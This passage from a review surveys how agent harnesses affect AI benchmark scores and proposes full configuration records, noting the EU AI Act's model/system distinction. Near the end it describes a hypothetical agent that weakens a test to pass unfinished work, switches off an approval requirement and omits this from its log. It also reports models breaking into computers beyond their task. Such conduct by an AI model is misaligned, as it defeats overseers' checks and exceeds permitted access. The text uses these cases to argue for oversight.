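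These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Liu and Han compared three finished products, each with a working connection to the test, whereas Zhang and colleagues included a harness they had deliberately stripped down. Without GenericAgent, the gaps in Zheng and colleagues' results are 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points, much closer to what Liu and Han found. A bad harness or a broken connection can ruin a good model's score. Differences among good harnesses are often too small to distinguish from chance, except for a few model-harness pairs that work unusually well or badly together.

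### Harnesses for stronger models

If harnesses mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, they should matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of varying strength in mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On 300 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

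This is moderate evidence at best. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points or more, so part of the change from 6 points to 2.67 on 300 tasks could be due to chance.

The pattern also reversed on harder work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. On a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the strongest models gained consistently from OpenCode. On all 200, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make good use of a complicated harness, while a strong model doesn't need one for routine repairs. If so, as models improve, the harness will matter less for tasks they have mastered but will still matter for new, harder ones.

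A component can also help on some tasks and hurt on others. Hu and colleagues found that shortening the model's history lowered ProgramBench scores by 4 to 5 points, presumably because it removed details the model needed later. When Wang and colleagues switched off a similar component during long web browser tasks, the history outgrew the available space in 67 of 72 attempts with one model, and that model's score fell by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

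### Reporting the whole configuration

Zhang and colleagues think researchers should compare models either in one stated harness or across several harnesses. A ranking from a single harness holds only for that harness. For the second approach, they accept a minimum of two models and two harnesses, as in the invented table. They also want every result to come with a "Harness Card", which describes the harness under seven headings, such as tools, context handling and permissions. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* criticizes the card for leaving out the harness version, the date of the experiment and the cost.

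Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the versions of the model, the harness, the test and the computing environment, and at least one extra run that changes something other than the model. Liu and Han want a rerun reported alongside every difference between harnesses. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting how often an agent finishes normally and submits something the test can score, whether or not it is right. That figure would have revealed the unusable patches immediately.

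Even a complete description can go out of date while an agent is working, because some agents now edit their own harnesses. Models can also write new ones. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to build a complete harness from a specification. It then tested each harness with a script in place of a language model, so the score depended only on the harness. GPT-6 Astra's harnesses did best, passing 53% of the checks.

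Gertler and colleagues published a specification in October 2026 that allows for such changes. It divides the harness into eight components:

- planning and the order of actions
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- the technical limits on what the agent can reach
- the permissions that say which actions need approval
- checks and logs
- the handling of time limits, retries and saved progress

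The specification calls for a record of what the developer released and which parts may change. For every run, the record should also include the starting configuration, each important change, and the final configuration and result. Suppose an agent edits a test so that it accepts unfinished work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. A description made at release would miss all three changes. The agent could also leave them out of a log it controls, so Gertler and colleagues want the log kept where the agent cannot write to it.

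They give a safety result as one reason for keeping such records. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computers outside their assigned task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions of its finished products instead of those of its research tests. Like a claim about capability, a claim that a model is safe may therefore be true in one harness and false in another.

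The proposal has practical limits. Companies may treat the details of a harness as trade secrets, and most of the evidence for the eight components comes from programming agents. Gertler and colleagues expect adoption to depend mainly on whether leaderboards and large buyers require a record.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also distinguishes a model from what people build around it. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It has no general definition of an AI model but defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into a variety of systems. According to an introductory passage, models are essential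 components of AI systems but become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

A harness can naturally be counted as one of these additional components. On that reading, Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 45.9% and 55.4% belong to two systems that contain the same model.

The Act places some duties on providers of general-purpose models and others on providers of systems. Gertler and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems must document how the components fit together, how they tested the system and which changes they planned in advance, and that these systems must log events automatically. The Act does not prescribe a common record of the harness. If a company replaces the harness of a high-risk system but keeps the model, the model's documentation can remain accurate while the system's becomes wrong.
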